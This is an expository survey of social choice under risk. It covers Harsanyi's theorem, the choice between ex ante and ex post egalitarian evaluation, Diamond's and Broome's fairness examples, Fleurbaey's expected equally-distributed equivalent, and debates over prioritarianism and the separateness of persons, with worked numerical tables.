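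The puzzle also arises for a whole population. Fleurbaey and Zuber limit the Pareto principle to policies under which everyone is equally well off in every state, so that nobody could object to following unanimous preferences because of inequality, but the contradiction remains. Many methods in cost-benefit analysis and the theory of fair division rank certain outcomes without using any information about attitudes to risk. When economists extend such a method to risky policies, they have to give up either expected utility or respect for unanimous preferences. In Dietrich's proposals, adding up each person's certain equivalent in welfare respects unanimous preferences but violates expected utility, while adding up expected welfare satisfies expected utility but can go against unanimous preferences.

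### What an egalitarian planner must give up

Under Harsanyi's theorem, a planner can dislike inequality of income, but only as much as people dislike risk to their own incomes. Suppose Ann and Bob both have logarithmic utility. For a planner who treats them alike, giving one 10 and the other 40 is as good as giving each 20, because 10 × 40 = 20 × 20. The planner's aversion to inequality is therefore $\varepsilon=1$, the same as Ann's and Bob's aversion to risk.

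A judge who compares only riskless distributions of income can consistently use $\varepsilon=2$ for the same two people, and so finds an income of 10 for one and 40 for the other only as good as 16 for each. Now suppose a coin toss decides who gets 10 and who gets 40. Ann and Bob both find the toss as good as a certain 20. If the judge agrees with them, the judge values the toss at 20 each even though both possible results are only as good as 16 each, which violates expected utility. If the judge values the toss at 16 each, the judge prefers a certain 17 for each of them, although Ann and Bob would both rather have the toss.

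Egalitarian economists and philosophers have taken both routes, and some question whether individuals should use expected utility. The theorem does not show whether any of its assumptions is wrong, or which one.

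## What should a planner do when each person also faces risk?

Putting states and persons in one table makes it easier to see an egalitarian planner's choice between expected utility and unanimous preferences. A policy with uncertain results, which we can call a prospect, gives each person an outcome in each state. Suppose a medical treatment is worth 1 to anyone who gets it, going without is worth 0, and a fair coin decides between two states. Under the prospect called Fixed, only Ann gets the treatment, however the coin lands. Under Toss, Ann gets it on heads and Bob gets it on tails. Under Shared, both get it on heads and neither does on tails.

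| | Fixed, heads | Fixed, tails | Toss, heads | Toss, tails | Shared, heads | Shared, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To value a prospect, a planner must combine utilities across persons and across states. An ex ante planner first works out each person's expected utility, then asks how equal those expected utilities are. An ex post planner first judges the distribution in each state, then averages those judgements across states. Both choose before the uncertainty is resolved, so the Latin names can mislead. Adler and Sanchirico (2006), in *Inequality and Uncertainty*, describe the difference as one between equality of prospects and prospects for equality.

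Suppose both planners combine two people's utilities, $a$ and $b$, into the equally-distributed equivalent $\left(\frac{\sqrt a+\sqrt b}{2}\right)^2$. If one person has 1 and the other 0, the equivalent is 0.25.

| Prospect | Expected utilities of Ann and Bob | Ex ante value | Equivalents on heads and tails | Ex post value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Toss | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
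| Shared | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 |

The ex ante planner is indifferent between Toss and Shared, because each person has an even chance in both. The ex post planner is indifferent between Fixed and Toss, because exactly one person gets the treatment in both.

### When the order makes no difference

A planner who takes plain averages at both steps values all three prospects at 0.5, in either order. If the planner averages across states but dislikes inequality between persons, the order sometimes matters. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), which this planner values more than either list, so averaging across states first gives a higher value. With averaging across states, the two orders always agree only if the planner also takes a weighted average across persons. *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016)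 cites more general results by Mongin and Pivato and by Zuber, in which requiring the two orders to agree leaves only utilitarianism.

Taking the minimum at both steps also gives the same answer in either order, but this rule ignores any gain outside the worst cell of the table. *A Story of Consistency* (Gonzalez and Pnevmatikos, 2023) derives both rules from one idea. Two colleagues must choose between working in a laboratory and in a café, and their utilities depend on the weather. If they would choose the café in sunshine and also in rain, they should choose it before they know the weather. If they use expected utilities based on the same forecast to make that earlier choice, then under a few mild conditions, such as anonymity, maximising the sum of utilities is the only rule that meets this requirement. If they use each person's worst utility instead, the only such rule is maximin. If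 they use expected utilities but different forecasts, no rule meets the requirement.

### Diamond's coin toss

Diamond objected to Harsanyi in 1967 that Toss is better than Fixed because it gives Bob a "fair shake". The two prospects are identical on heads. On tails, Fixed treats Ann and Toss treats Bob, and an impartial planner thinks these results equally good. The sure-thing principle then implies that the prospects are equally good. Diamond accepted this principle for individuals, who may care only about how things end up, but rejected it for a society, which also cares about how it reaches its decisions.

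Mongin and Pivato show that a much weaker principle is enough, namely that two prospects are equally good if their results are equally good in every state. So Diamond's example is a problem for ex post egalitarians as well as for Harsanyi. They also mention a similar example from the economist Mark Machina. A mother has one present and two children, and she would rather draw lots than simply give it to either child.

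Harsanyi replied by pointing to the lottery of birth and by arguing that planners should meet the same standards of rationality as anyone else. Sen answered that the second argument assumes what is in dispute, because the example is a test of what rationality requires of a planner.

Broome proposed counting unfairness as part of the outcome. Bob is in a different position if he lost a fair toss than if he never had a chance, so writing 0 in both cases is a mistake. Suppose having had a chance is worth 0.1 to the loser, though the proposal doesn't determine this number. Each result of Toss then has utilities of 1 and 0.1, with an equivalent of 0.43, and an ex post planner prefers Toss to Fixed without changing the rule. Fleurbaey agrees that anyone who prefers the toss must think the utilities leave something out, but would like a theory that states the fairness requirements explicitly.

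Adler and Sanchirico use another of Broome's examples to argue that equal expected utilities are a poor measure of fairness. A planner who must give a good to one of two people knows which is shorter but not which has less Jewish ancestry. Giving the good to whoever turns out to have less Jewish ancestry equalises their expected utilities, while giving it to the shorter person does not. Yet choosing by ancestry is no fairer than choosing by height, and given the history of discrimination it may be worse.

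### What each order costs

Given a choice between Toss and a sure 0.4 for each person, the ex ante planner chooses Toss, by 0.5 to 0.4, even though Toss is certain to leave one person at 1 and the other at 0, an outcome the same planner values at only 0.25. Fleurbaey gives an example in which climate change either benefits the far north and south and harms low latitudes, or does the reverse. Either way, the distribution of well-being ends up much worse than without climate change. If nobody's expected utility falls, an ex ante planner considers the change harmless.

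The ex ante planner may also reverse a decision once the coin has landed. If it lands heads, the planner can treat Ann or toss again. This is the same choice as the one between Fixed and Toss, so the planner tosses again, and would do so after every toss. In an example from Adler and Sanchirico, a planner has 100 units of utility to give to one of two people, and each further toss uses up one unit. A planner who values a distribution at the total minus half the gap between the two people keeps tossing until only 2 units are left. An ex ante planner who foresees such changes of mind might accept a loss to make later redistribution impossible, and then regret it.

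Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal replied that a planner can count chances from a fixed date, so that after one toss Bob has had his chance and nobody owes him another. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2015), in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, accept that this can deal with the reversals. They think it is a more serious problem that the planner can choose a prospect whose result is worse than the alternative's, however the uncertainty resolves.

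The ex post planner avoids both problems by choosing the sure 0.4, but Ann and Bob each expect 0.5 from Toss and would both rather have it. This conflict does not depend on the square root. Any ex post planner averse to inequality values Toss below a sure 0.5 for each person. If small changes in utility have only small effects on the planner's valuation, the planner will also prefer some sure amount just under 0.5 to Toss, though Ann and Bob would both choose Toss.

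Adler and Sanchirico accept this result. Ann and Bob each consider only their own prospects, while the planner also cares how they compare, so it is unsurprising that the planner disagrees with them. Fleurbaey has a different argument, which I find harder to dismiss.

Before the coin lands, the planner knows that one person will end up with 1 and the other with 0, but not which. If Ann and Bob knew how the coin would land, the loser would prefer the sure 0.4, so their agreement depends on neither knowing. A planner who chooses 0.4 sides with the loser, whoever that is. The argument assumes that there is already a fact about how the coin will land. Fleurbaey concedes that someone who believes the world is truly indeterministic would object, but thinks that most risk in practice is ignorance of facts.

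The two planners can also disagree about ordinary policies. Vaccinating everybody against a future epidemic places a small burden on each person. Quarantining the infected creates a smaller total burden, but one that falls heavily on a few people. If everyone faces the same risk and quarantine gives higher expected well-being, an ex ante planner chooses quarantine, while an ex post planner may choose vaccination.

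### Fleurbaey's expected equivalent

Fleurbaey's argument for overruling people does not apply to Shared, because the planner does not know the final distribution, and Ann and Bob will be equal whatever happens. But a planner who follows a common ex post rule, maximizing the expected sum of a concave function of each person's utility, still overrules them. If the function is the square root, Shared has an average value per person of 0.5(1) + 0.5(0) = 0.5, and a sure 0.4 each has $\sqrt{0.4}$, or about 0.63. The planner picks the sure 0.4, although both people prefer Shared and neither option can produce inequality. Adler and Sanchirico point out that this planner would overrule even Robinson Crusoe, who lives alone.

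The remedy is to convert each state's distribution into its equally-distributed equivalent before averaging across states, as in the ex post column above. Fleurbaey calls this the expected equally-distributed equivalent and derives it from three principles:

- If one prospect's result is at least as good as another's in every state, the prospect is at least as good.
- If everyone is equal in every state, the planner follows their expected utilities.
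- If there is no risk and everyone is better off under one option, that option is better.

Every distribution has an equivalent, by the third principle. In Toss, it is 0.25 whether the coin lands heads or tails. The first principle lets us replace each result with 0.25 for both people without changing the prospect's value. The new prospect has no inequality in any state, so the planner values it at its expected utility, by the second principle. The same steps work for any prospect, so a planner who accepts the three principles must rank prospects by their expected equivalents.

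Some versions of the rule respect individual preferences more than others. Suppose Ann gets 1 either way, and Bob can have a sure 0.45 or an even chance of 1 or 0. Bob prefers the gamble. With the square root, the gamble is worth 0.625 to the planner and the sure amount about 0.70, so the planner overrules Bob. With rank weights of 3/4 for the worse-off person and 1/4 for the better-off one, the gamble is still worth 0.625 but the sure amount is worth only 0.5875, so the planner chooses the gamble. Fleurbaey proves that, given anonymity and continuity, only rank-weighted versions follow unanimous preferences whenever people keep the same rank in every state. These weights also give Fixed, Toss and Shared the same values as before, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5.

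The rule also gives different values to hazards with the same expected number of deaths. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a 0.5 chance of dying, with life worth 1 and death 0. The square-root version gives 0.25 if exactly one of them will die, 0.375 if their risks are independent, and 0.5 if they will live or die together. Under this rule, a planner should therefore pay most to prevent the hazard that is certain to kill someone. Many people instead think the hazard that might kill everybody is the worst. Fleurbaey suspects that they are worrying about later generations, whom his framework already counts among the people at risk.

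### People the choice does not affect

A planner who uses expected equivalents cannot ignore people whom a choice doesn't affect. Suppose Bob has a sure utility of 0.5, and Ann can have either a sure 0.5 or a coin flip that gives her 1.01 on heads and 0.01 on tails. Her expected utility from the flip is 0.51, so she prefers it. If the planner calculates equivalents with the square root, the flip gives about 0.73 on heads and 0.16 on tails, an average of 0.45, which is less than the 0.5 from the sure option. The planner refuses Ann the gamble because of how she might compare with Bob, who gets 0.5 either way.

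We might ask the planner to let a group take any risk that all its members want, provided they share the same fate and the risk doesn't affect anyone else. Fleurbaey shows that this is incompatible with any aversion to inequality, given his principle about states:

1. Ann's gamble, with Bob at 0.5, is better than a sure 0.5 for both, because only Ann takes a risk and she wants it.
2. A sure 0.5 for both is better than a prospect that gives both of them 0.74 on heads and 0.24 on tails, because each expects only 0.49 from that.
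3. Ann's gamble must therefore be better than the prospect of 0.74 or 0.24 for both.
4. But on heads the planner prefers 0.74 each to 1.01 and 0.5, and on tails 0.24 each to 0.01 and 0.5. The shared prospect is better in both states.

For a planner who is only slightly averse to inequality, changes smaller than 0.01 produce the same contradiction. Only planners who rank prospects by a weighted sum of expected utilities avoid it. This is close to Harsanyi's conclusion, but Fleurbaey reaches it without assuming that the planner uses expected utility.

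In practice, only the dead face no risk, so to judge a risk that living people want to take, the planner would have to know how well their ancestors lived. Leaving the dead out makes the judgement depend on when the planner makes it, because more people will have died by next year. Fleurbaey does not think it absurd to take ancestors into account. Under the rank-weighted versions, living people may take any risk they all want as long as they stay better off than their ancestors in every state, a condition that resembles sustainability.

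### Mixed rules

Neither order gives the ranking that many people find natural, which puts Shared first, Toss second and Fixed last. One approach to uncertainty computes a total under each of several lists of weights and takes the lowest. In 1997 Elchanan Ben-Porath, Gilboa and Schmeidler extended this idea to the cells of the table, where each cell stands for one person in one state. Mongin and Pivato illustrate the rule with four lists of weights.

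| Weights on Ann (heads, tails) | Weights on Bob (heads, tails) | Fixed | Toss | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.4, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.1, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Lowest total | | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In 2004, Thibault Gajdos and Eric Maurin considered a broader class of rules, which take a weighted average of an ex ante value and an ex post value. With equal weights and the square-root equivalent, Fixed is worth 0.25, Toss 0.375 and Shared 0.5.

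Fleurbaey objects that such averages combine the faults of both orders. With equal weights, the planner prefers Toss to a sure 0.35 for each person, although each possible result of Toss is worth only 0.25. The same planner prefers a sure 0.4 for each person to Toss, although Ann and Bob both prefer Toss. The four lists of weights produce the same two faults, but at slightly different sure amounts. Mongin and Pivato add that it is unclear how a planner should choose the lists or what the weights mean.

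### Outcomes that include what might have happened

Fleurbaey and colleagues gave Broome's idea a formula. In their main example, the planner judges a person's final situation by a weighted average of the utility the person actually gets and the utility the person could expect beforehand. With equal weights, Bob's situation is 0.5(0) + 0.5(0.5) = 0.25 if he loses the toss and 0 if he never had a chance. This solves Diamond's problem without an arbitrary bonus for the loser, but the planner still has to choose the weights.

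If the planner then adds up some function of these blends across persons and states, Toss and Shared get the same total. Each person faces the same even chance in both, and the sum doesn't depend on whether Ann and Bob win together. Fleurbaey and colleagues prove that only additive rules of this kind satisfy their full set of conditions, which include strong requirements to ignore unaffected people. If the planner also follows people's own preferences when there is no inequality, inequality in the final results cannot matter.

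Weakening those requirements allows a second family of rules. One rule in this family, for two people, adds a constant to the blended utilities to keep them positive, takes their geometric mean in each state, and then averages across states. With a constant of 1, Fixed is worth $\sqrt{2\times1}$, or about 1.414, Toss is worth $\sqrt{1.75\times1.25}$, or about 1.479, and Shared is worth (1.75 + 1.25)/2 = 1.5. This is the natural ranking, and Shared is as good as a sure 0.5 for each person, as Ann and Bob think it is. But the planner still overrules them by choosing a sure 0.49 each, which is worth 1.49, over Toss, which both of them prefer. People unaffected by the choice can also still influence it, and whatever constant the planner picks, the rule fails if utilities can be negative enough. Fleurbaey and colleagues conclude that a planner averse to inequality still has to accept some irrationality,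 some paternalism or some influence from people with nothing at stake.

### Opportunity as an ex ante idea

Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, apply the ex ante order to whole societies. They divide a population into types by circumstances that people do not choose, such as their parents' income, and treat the distribution of incomes within each type as the prospect its members faced. The planner works out each type's expected utility $U_s$ and combines the types, whose population shares are $q_s$, by

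$$V=-\frac1\theta\ln\Big(\sum_s q_s\,e^{-\theta U_s}\Big),$$

where a higher $\theta$ means more aversion to unequal opportunity.

In their example, 20 percent of people have rich parents and 80 percent have poor ones, and everyone earns either \$1 or \$2. The chance of earning \$2 is 0.9 with rich parents and 0.4 with poor ones, so half the population earns each amount. With logarithmic utility and $\theta=5$, this society is as good as one in which everyone earns about \$1.37. If everyone had an even chance of each income, the incomes in the population would be the same, but the figure would be \$1.41. The planner in effect gives the children of poor parents 96 percent of the weight.

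Because the planner measures prospects by circumstances of birth, luck after birth gives no reason for another toss, much as in Epstein and Segal's reply. But the planner is also indifferent between Toss and Shared, as in the ex ante approach, because only the chances within each type matter. For the United States, the method gives few rankings of birth cohorts or regions that hold for every plausible $\theta$. For example, mobility between generations fell substantially from the 1950s to the 1960s cohorts, but welfare did not fall correspondingly at low, plausible values of $\theta$.

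### When people disagree about the probabilities

So far Ann, Bob and the planner have agreed about the chances. When they disagree, unanimity is a weaker reason for a planner to act. Hayashi and Lombardi discuss an example from Gilboa, Dov Samet and Schmeidler in which two people want to fight a duel because each expects to win. Suppose winning is worth 10, losing −30 and not fighting 0, and both are 90 percent sure of winning. Each expects 0.9(10) − 0.1(30) = 6, so both prefer to fight. But one of them must lose, so their utilities will add up to −20. If they agreed on each person's chance of winning, at least one of them would not want to fight. Mongin called such agreement spurious unanimity, because it depends on opposite beliefs offsetting opposite interests.

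Mongin proved in 1995 that the problem goes beyond odd cases. Suppose Ann, Bob and the planner all satisfy Savage's axioms, the planner follows Ann and Bob whenever they agree, and Ann and Bob rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. If their utility functions differ, their probabilities must be identical. To see why, suppose Ann thinks the chance of sunshine is 0.8 and Bob thinks it is 0.2. A planner who adds their expected utilities counts Ann's utility four times as much as Bob's in sunshine, and a quarter as much in rain. The planner would therefore give Ann more when the sun shines, merely because she thought sunshine more likely than Bob did. Savage's axioms do not allow the value of a distribution to depend on the weather in this way. Mongin and Pivato explain that the impossibility remains even if the planner only has to prefer a prospect that gives a better result in every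 state.

Another possible escape is to let people and planners leave some prospects unranked. In a result by Eric Danan and colleagues, each person regards a set of probabilities as possible and rejects the rest. If Ann thinks the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.5 and Bob thinks it is between 0.4 and 0.6, the planner can give weight to both by using probabilities from 0.4 to 0.5. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, lets people consider some probabilities more plausible than others and finds that this overlap is then not enough. If Ann finds 0.45 the most plausible and Bob 0.46, the planner must ignore one of them, however reasonable each finds the other's figure. The proof assumes that each person cares about the difference between some two outcomes that everyone else is indifferent between.

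These results make the unanimity principle the obvious one to weaken. A planner must take people's values as given, but evidence can show that their probabilities are wrong. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that the planner follow unanimous preferences only when the prospects depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. The planner's utility is then a weighted sum of people's utilities, and the planner's probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the planner assigns each dueller a 0.5 chance of winning and an expected utility of −10, and so opposes the duel.

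Hayashi and Lombardi use a different restriction, which also works when there are too few states for people to agree about any interesting event. The planner must follow a unanimous preference only if everyone would be better off according to each person's beliefs. The duel is bad for Bob according to Ann's beliefs, so the planner need not allow it. This restriction allows an ex post planner to be averse to both inequality and uncertainty, whereas a planner who respects every unanimous preference can only add up utilities.

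Neither restriction helps when people have different information. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, three states have probabilities of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49. One prospect pays Ann and Bob 100 each in the first and third states and nothing in the second. The other pays them 100 each in the second state and nothing in the first and third. Ann learns that the third state is impossible, and Bob learns that the first is. Each now thinks the first prospect has a 96 percent chance of paying 100. They agree on the probability of each payoff and on what is good for both of them, so under either restriction the planner should choose the first prospect. But their combined evidence shows that the second state is the true one, so the first prospect will pay nothing. The planner could discover this by asking Ann and Bob for their evidence, but not from the payoff probabilities alone.

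## Is a trade-off between persons like a trade-off between one person's possible futures?

Putting persons and states in the same table does not settle whether a planner should weigh persons the way a chooser weighs states. Two differences are relevant. First, only one state occurs, whereas all the persons exist. Second, someone who loses a gamble had a chance of winning it, but a person who loses so that another can gain may never have had such a chance.

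### What never happens and what other people have

Suppose three states are equally likely. A chooser can pick payoffs of (4, 4) or (2, 8) in the first two, and the payoff in the third is the same either way. If the third state occurs, the choice makes no difference, and if it does not, the chooser never receives that state's payoff. It is therefore hard to see how that payoff could matter to the choice. This is a standard argument for separability across states.

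The argument fails if the three positions are Ann, Bob and Cecil. Cecil's utility is as real as Ann's, and Ann really is worse or better off than Cecil. A planner who cares how well off people are compared with one another has a reason to consider Cecil's utility before choosing between (4, 4) and (2, 8) for Ann and Bob. So a person can consistently accept separability for states and reject it for persons, and anyone who wants it for persons must defend it separately.

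In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Derek Parfit (2012) describes prioritarianism as the view that we have stronger reasons to benefit people the worse off they are. He compares badly off people to mountaineers, who find it harder to breathe the higher they climb and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. In the same way, a benefit to one person, Ann, matters more if her life is going badly, and it would matter just as much if another person, Cecil, did not exist. Utilitarians also value Ann's benefit without regard to Cecil, because they count a gain of a given size equally whoever receives it.

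Egalitarians, in Parfit's sense, think it bad in itself if some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Cecil's utility then matters because it affects how much inequality there is. Parfit's main objection is that egalitarians must see something good in levelling down. If some people see well and others are partly blind, they must say that it would be in one way better if everyone became completely blind. Moderate egalitarians reply that this would still be worse overall. Parfit answers that we can also judge a theory by what it counts as an improvement, and many people cannot see any improvement here. He thinks the objection has considerable force but is not decisive.

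Parfit also asks whether inequality could be bad for the people who have less. Before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, people in Europe could have been worse off than people in America without either group knowing the other existed. Parfit doubts that the Americans' good fortune would have made life worse for the Europeans. An egalitarian can agree and still think the inequality would have made the world worse.

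Parfit gives a further example, meant to show that priority explains something that inequality cannot. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer a hundred years of agony, and in another a billion people each suffer one minute. The total is about 1,500 years in the first and 1,900 in the second, yet Parfit thinks the first is clearly worse. A dislike of inequality cannot explain this judgment, because everyone within each hell is equally badly off. The example is weaker than it looks, because the two hells contain different people, and Parfit says his prioritarian principles do not apply when different people would exist. If the same billion people existed in both, all but fifteen would escape the hundred years of agony in the first, and egalitarians could object to that inequality.

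This dispute affects which function a planner should use, but not whether it makes sense to compare the planner with an individual chooser. Someone could evaluate gambles by expected utility and policies by rank-weighted utility because people stand in relations to one another that states do not. Both rules still start from a list of utilities and their weights.

### Who gets the gain that goes with a loss

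Rawls accused utilitarians of extending one person's principle of rational choice to a whole society, and so of not taking seriously the distinction between persons. Weithman explains that the charge concerned how a person distributes benefits over the stages of a life. David Gauthier had made a similar criticism in 1963 and proposed giving weight to equality as well as to total utility. Thomas Nagel developed the point in 1970. Robert Nozick added in 1974 that a person may go to the dentist to avoid worse pain later, but that society is not a further person who enjoys the benefit when one member suffers for another. He concluded that people have rights that others may not override for a greater total.

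The dentist's patient is compensated for the pain by the benefit, but a gambler who loses gets only the loss. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, accept that a risk often brings no such compensation, because only one of the two futures, good or bad, will happen. But both futures belong to the same person, so we can expose someone to a risk for that person's own sake. For a gambler who loses, the fact that the gamble was worth taking serves in place of compensation.

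If only gains to the same person could justify a loss, almost every policy would be wrong, because a planner could make only Pareto improvements, as David Brink argues (cited in Porter 2012, *In Defence of the Priority View*). A more plausible reading of the separateness of persons is that it forbids imposing *unjustified* losses on some people for the benefit of others, which leaves each theory to say which losses are justified. Utilitarians would take one unit of well-being from a very badly off person to avoid taking two from a very well off one. Prioritarians and egalitarians can both refuse to do this, so Porter thinks both take the separateness of persons seriously.

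### One patient or a group

Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve think that prioritarians still make a mistake about the separateness of persons. In the main example of their 2009 paper, *Why it matters that some are worse off than others*, a patient has an even chance of developing a very severe impairment, which would leave them unable to sit up for much of the time, or a slight one, which would limit how far they can walk without difficulty. A stranger who wants to do the right thing must choose between two treatments before anyone knows which impairment will develop. One treatment works only on the very severe impairment, and would let the patient sit up but not move about without help. The other works only on the slight impairment and would restore full health.

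The patient is indifferent between the treatments. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger may reasonably be indifferent too, as long as we set aside how well off other people are. But suppose the stranger must choose one treatment for a group of people who all share the patient's preferences, and half of them will develop the very severe impairment and half the slight one. In this case, Otsuka and Voorhoeve think the stranger should choose the treatment for the very severe impairment, and they cite survey research in which other people made the same judgment.

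Suppose, for illustration, that life with the very severe impairment has a utility of 0.2, or 0.4 after treatment, and that life with the slight impairment has a utility of 0.8, or 1 after treatment.

| Treatment | Very severe impairment | Slight impairment | Average utility | Average square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the very severe impairment | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| For the slight impairment | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.72 |

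The two middle columns can represent one patient's equally likely futures or the two halves of the group. A utilitarian is indifferent in both cases, and a prioritarian who adds square roots of utility chooses the treatment for the very severe impairment in both. Any other rule that depends only on the distribution of utility also ranks the treatments the same way in both cases, because the distribution is the same. A stranger who shares Otsuka and Voorhoeve's judgements therefore needs one function for the single patient and another for the group.

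Prioritarians cannot easily make that change. They give more weight to the very severe impairment because of how bad it is to live with, and it is just as bad for the single patient. If the patient slightly prefers the treatment for the slight impairment, a prioritarian stranger may still have to give the other treatment, although it has a lower expected utility for the only person affected.

#### Porter's reply

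Porter does not find this result strange, since the stranger would be saving the patient from the chance of a mostly bedridden life. A sensible explanation is that helping someone matters more when their condition is worse. Otsuka and Voorhoeve cite research to show that people make the same judgement about one patient as they would for themselves. Porter points out that the respondents rated how bad various conditions were, not which treatment a stranger ought to give. Without better evidence, a prioritarian can deny that any shift is needed.

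He adds that if prioritarians make a mistake, it cannot be about the separateness of persons, because they make it when only one person is involved. At most they ignore the unity of the individual, the fact that a person's possible futures all belong to that person. A prioritarian might accept that this fact is a justification for taking the risk but deny that it bears on justice.

Porter draws a comparison with Emma, who deserves ten years in prison for killing someone. A judge could instead give her an even chance of fifteen years or immediate freedom. The judge could justify the gamble on the ground that the chance of freedom would be Emma's own, but someone who thinks she deserves exactly ten years will not be persuaded. Porter discusses a weakness in this comparison, which is that punishment is not usually meant to benefit the prisoner, whereas the stranger is trying to help the patient.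 It is therefore harder to see why the patient's own prospects should not matter. Porter also accepts that his defence makes it unjust to give someone the treatment with the higher expected utility, which may seem counterintuitive.

#### Parfit's reply

Parfit argues that the contrast between one person and several disappears from each person's point of view. Suppose Tom is equally likely to be at a well-being of 10 or 80, and we must decide what to do before we find out. One act would raise him from 10 to 20 if he is badly off, and another would raise him from 80 to 91 if he is well off. In a second case, one of two people, Tom and Ted, is at 10 and the other is at 80, but we do not know which is which. We can raise either the badly off person by 10 or the well off one by 11.

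Tom's prospects are the same in both cases. If he turns out to be at 10 and we did not help him, we can tell him in either case that the act we chose gave him a higher expected benefit. Otsuka thinks this answer is good enough when Tom is alone but not when Ted exists. Parfit asks why Tom's complaint should have force in only one case.

Otsuka replies that, with two people, someone is certain to be badly off and to lose out to someone better off. Parfit answers that if an act is right when its good effects are certain, it should also be right when they are merely likely. If we should save ten lives rather than five, we should also prefer a one in two chance of saving ten to a one in two chance of saving five.

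The argument shows that Tom's own prospects cannot explain the difference, but an explanation could still depend on Ted. If we help the well-off person and Tom is at 10, Ted rises to 91 while Tom gets nothing. When Tom is alone, no one is in Ted's position. This contrast is the ex post planner's reason for overruling people whose interests will turn out to conflict.

Parfit also doubts that egalitarians can treat Tom's case as one without inequality. If most other people are at 50, helping Tom when he is at 10 reduces the gap between him and them. Otsuka and Voorhoeve accept this, and say that they object to the prioritarian's explanation rather than to the choice. So they ask us to consider the single patient in isolation. Voorhoeve compares this to how Galileo set aside air resistance to see how objects would fall without it.

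### Albert's gamble and Bob's gain

The medical cases compare one person with many, so a stranger can respond by changing the function. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey construct a pair of cases in which changing the function does not help, because both cases involve the same two people.

Albert and Bob are ten years old and have a considerable visual impairment, and each has a utility of 0.8. In the first case, Albert is equally likely to gain full sight, at utility 1, or to lose some more of his sight, while Bob's sight will not change. In the second case, it is equally likely that Bob will gain full sight or that Albert will lose some more of his. A stranger can intervene to keep both children at 0.8. The table shows what happens if the stranger does nothing and Albert's possible loss of utility is 0.1.

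| Case | Child | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albert has the gain and the loss | Albert | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| | Bob | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Bob has the gain, Albert the loss | Albert | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| | Bob | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

When Albert has both the chance and the risk, the stranger can tell him that doing nothing was the best choice for him. When Albert has the risk but Bob has the chance, the stranger can only say that Albert ran the risk for Bob's sake, and Albert ends up worse off than Bob whatever happens. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey conclude that, for losses of some size, the stranger may do nothing in the first case but must intervene in the second.

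In both cases, one child has 1 and the other 0.8 in state 1, and one has 0.7 and the other 0.8 in state 2. A planner who looks only at the distribution in each state therefore cannot tell the cases apart. This rules out utilitarianism, prioritarianism about outcomes, an egalitarianism that considers only how unequal the outcomes are, and any mixture of these views. It also rules out Fleurbaey's own expected equally-distributed equivalent. With rank weights of 3/4 for the worse-off child and 1/4 for the other, its value is 0.7875 in both cases, so the planner intervenes in both and refuses Albert a gamble that is in his interest.

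The analogy is limited because exchanging persons and states preserves the form of the table but not the justification for a trade-off. We can defend a loss to Albert in one state by pointing to a gain he might have had in another, but we cannot defend it to him in the same way by pointing to a gain for Bob. A planner who accepts this must keep track of which person has which outcome in every state.

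It also casts doubt on the idea that what would have happened in another state is irrelevant. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey do not reject the sure-thing principle. Like Broome, they count what Albert could have had as part of what happens to him, so two states with the same utilities may still differ morally.

#### Fair chances

An egalitarian can tell the cases apart by caring about chances as well as outcomes. Doing nothing gives Albert and Bob expected utilities of 0.85 and 0.8 in the first case and 0.75 and 0.9 in the second, so their chances are more unequal in the second. If we apply the same rank weights to these expected utilities, doing nothing is worth 0.8125 in the first case and 0.7875 in the second. Since the alternative is a sure 0.8, the planner lets Albert take his own gamble in the first case but does not make him run a risk for Bob in the second.

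Giving people equal chances can lead to worse outcomes. Suppose both children will go blind without treatment. One treatment would give Albert 1 and Bob 0.65 for certain. Another would give one child 0.95 and the other 0.6, with each child equally likely to get 0.95. Someone who thinks equal chances are fair has a reason to choose the second treatment, though both the better-off and the worse-off child would do slightly worse. The philosopher David Wasserman thinks equal chances matter only as a way of ensuring impartiality, and Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey leave that dispute open.

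#### Priority for people with poor prospects

Parfit thinks prioritarians can also explain the shift. In his example, Jack is 40 and needs treatment. One treatment would let him live to 70, and another would give him an even chance of living to 60 or 90. In a second case, the safe treatment would let both Jack and Jill live to 70. The risky treatment would make it equally likely that Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or that Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. To compare the cases, suppose Jill also exists in the first one and will live to 70 whatever we do.

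The risky treatment then gives Jack a life expectancy of 75 and Jill 70 in the first case, and Jack 65 and Jill 80 in the second. The total is 145 in both cases, but in the second, fewer of the years go to the person with the worse prospects. A prioritarian who gives extra weight to people with poor prospects, and not only to people whose lives turn out badly, therefore has less reason to choose the risky treatment in the second case. This explanation does not assume that inequality is bad.

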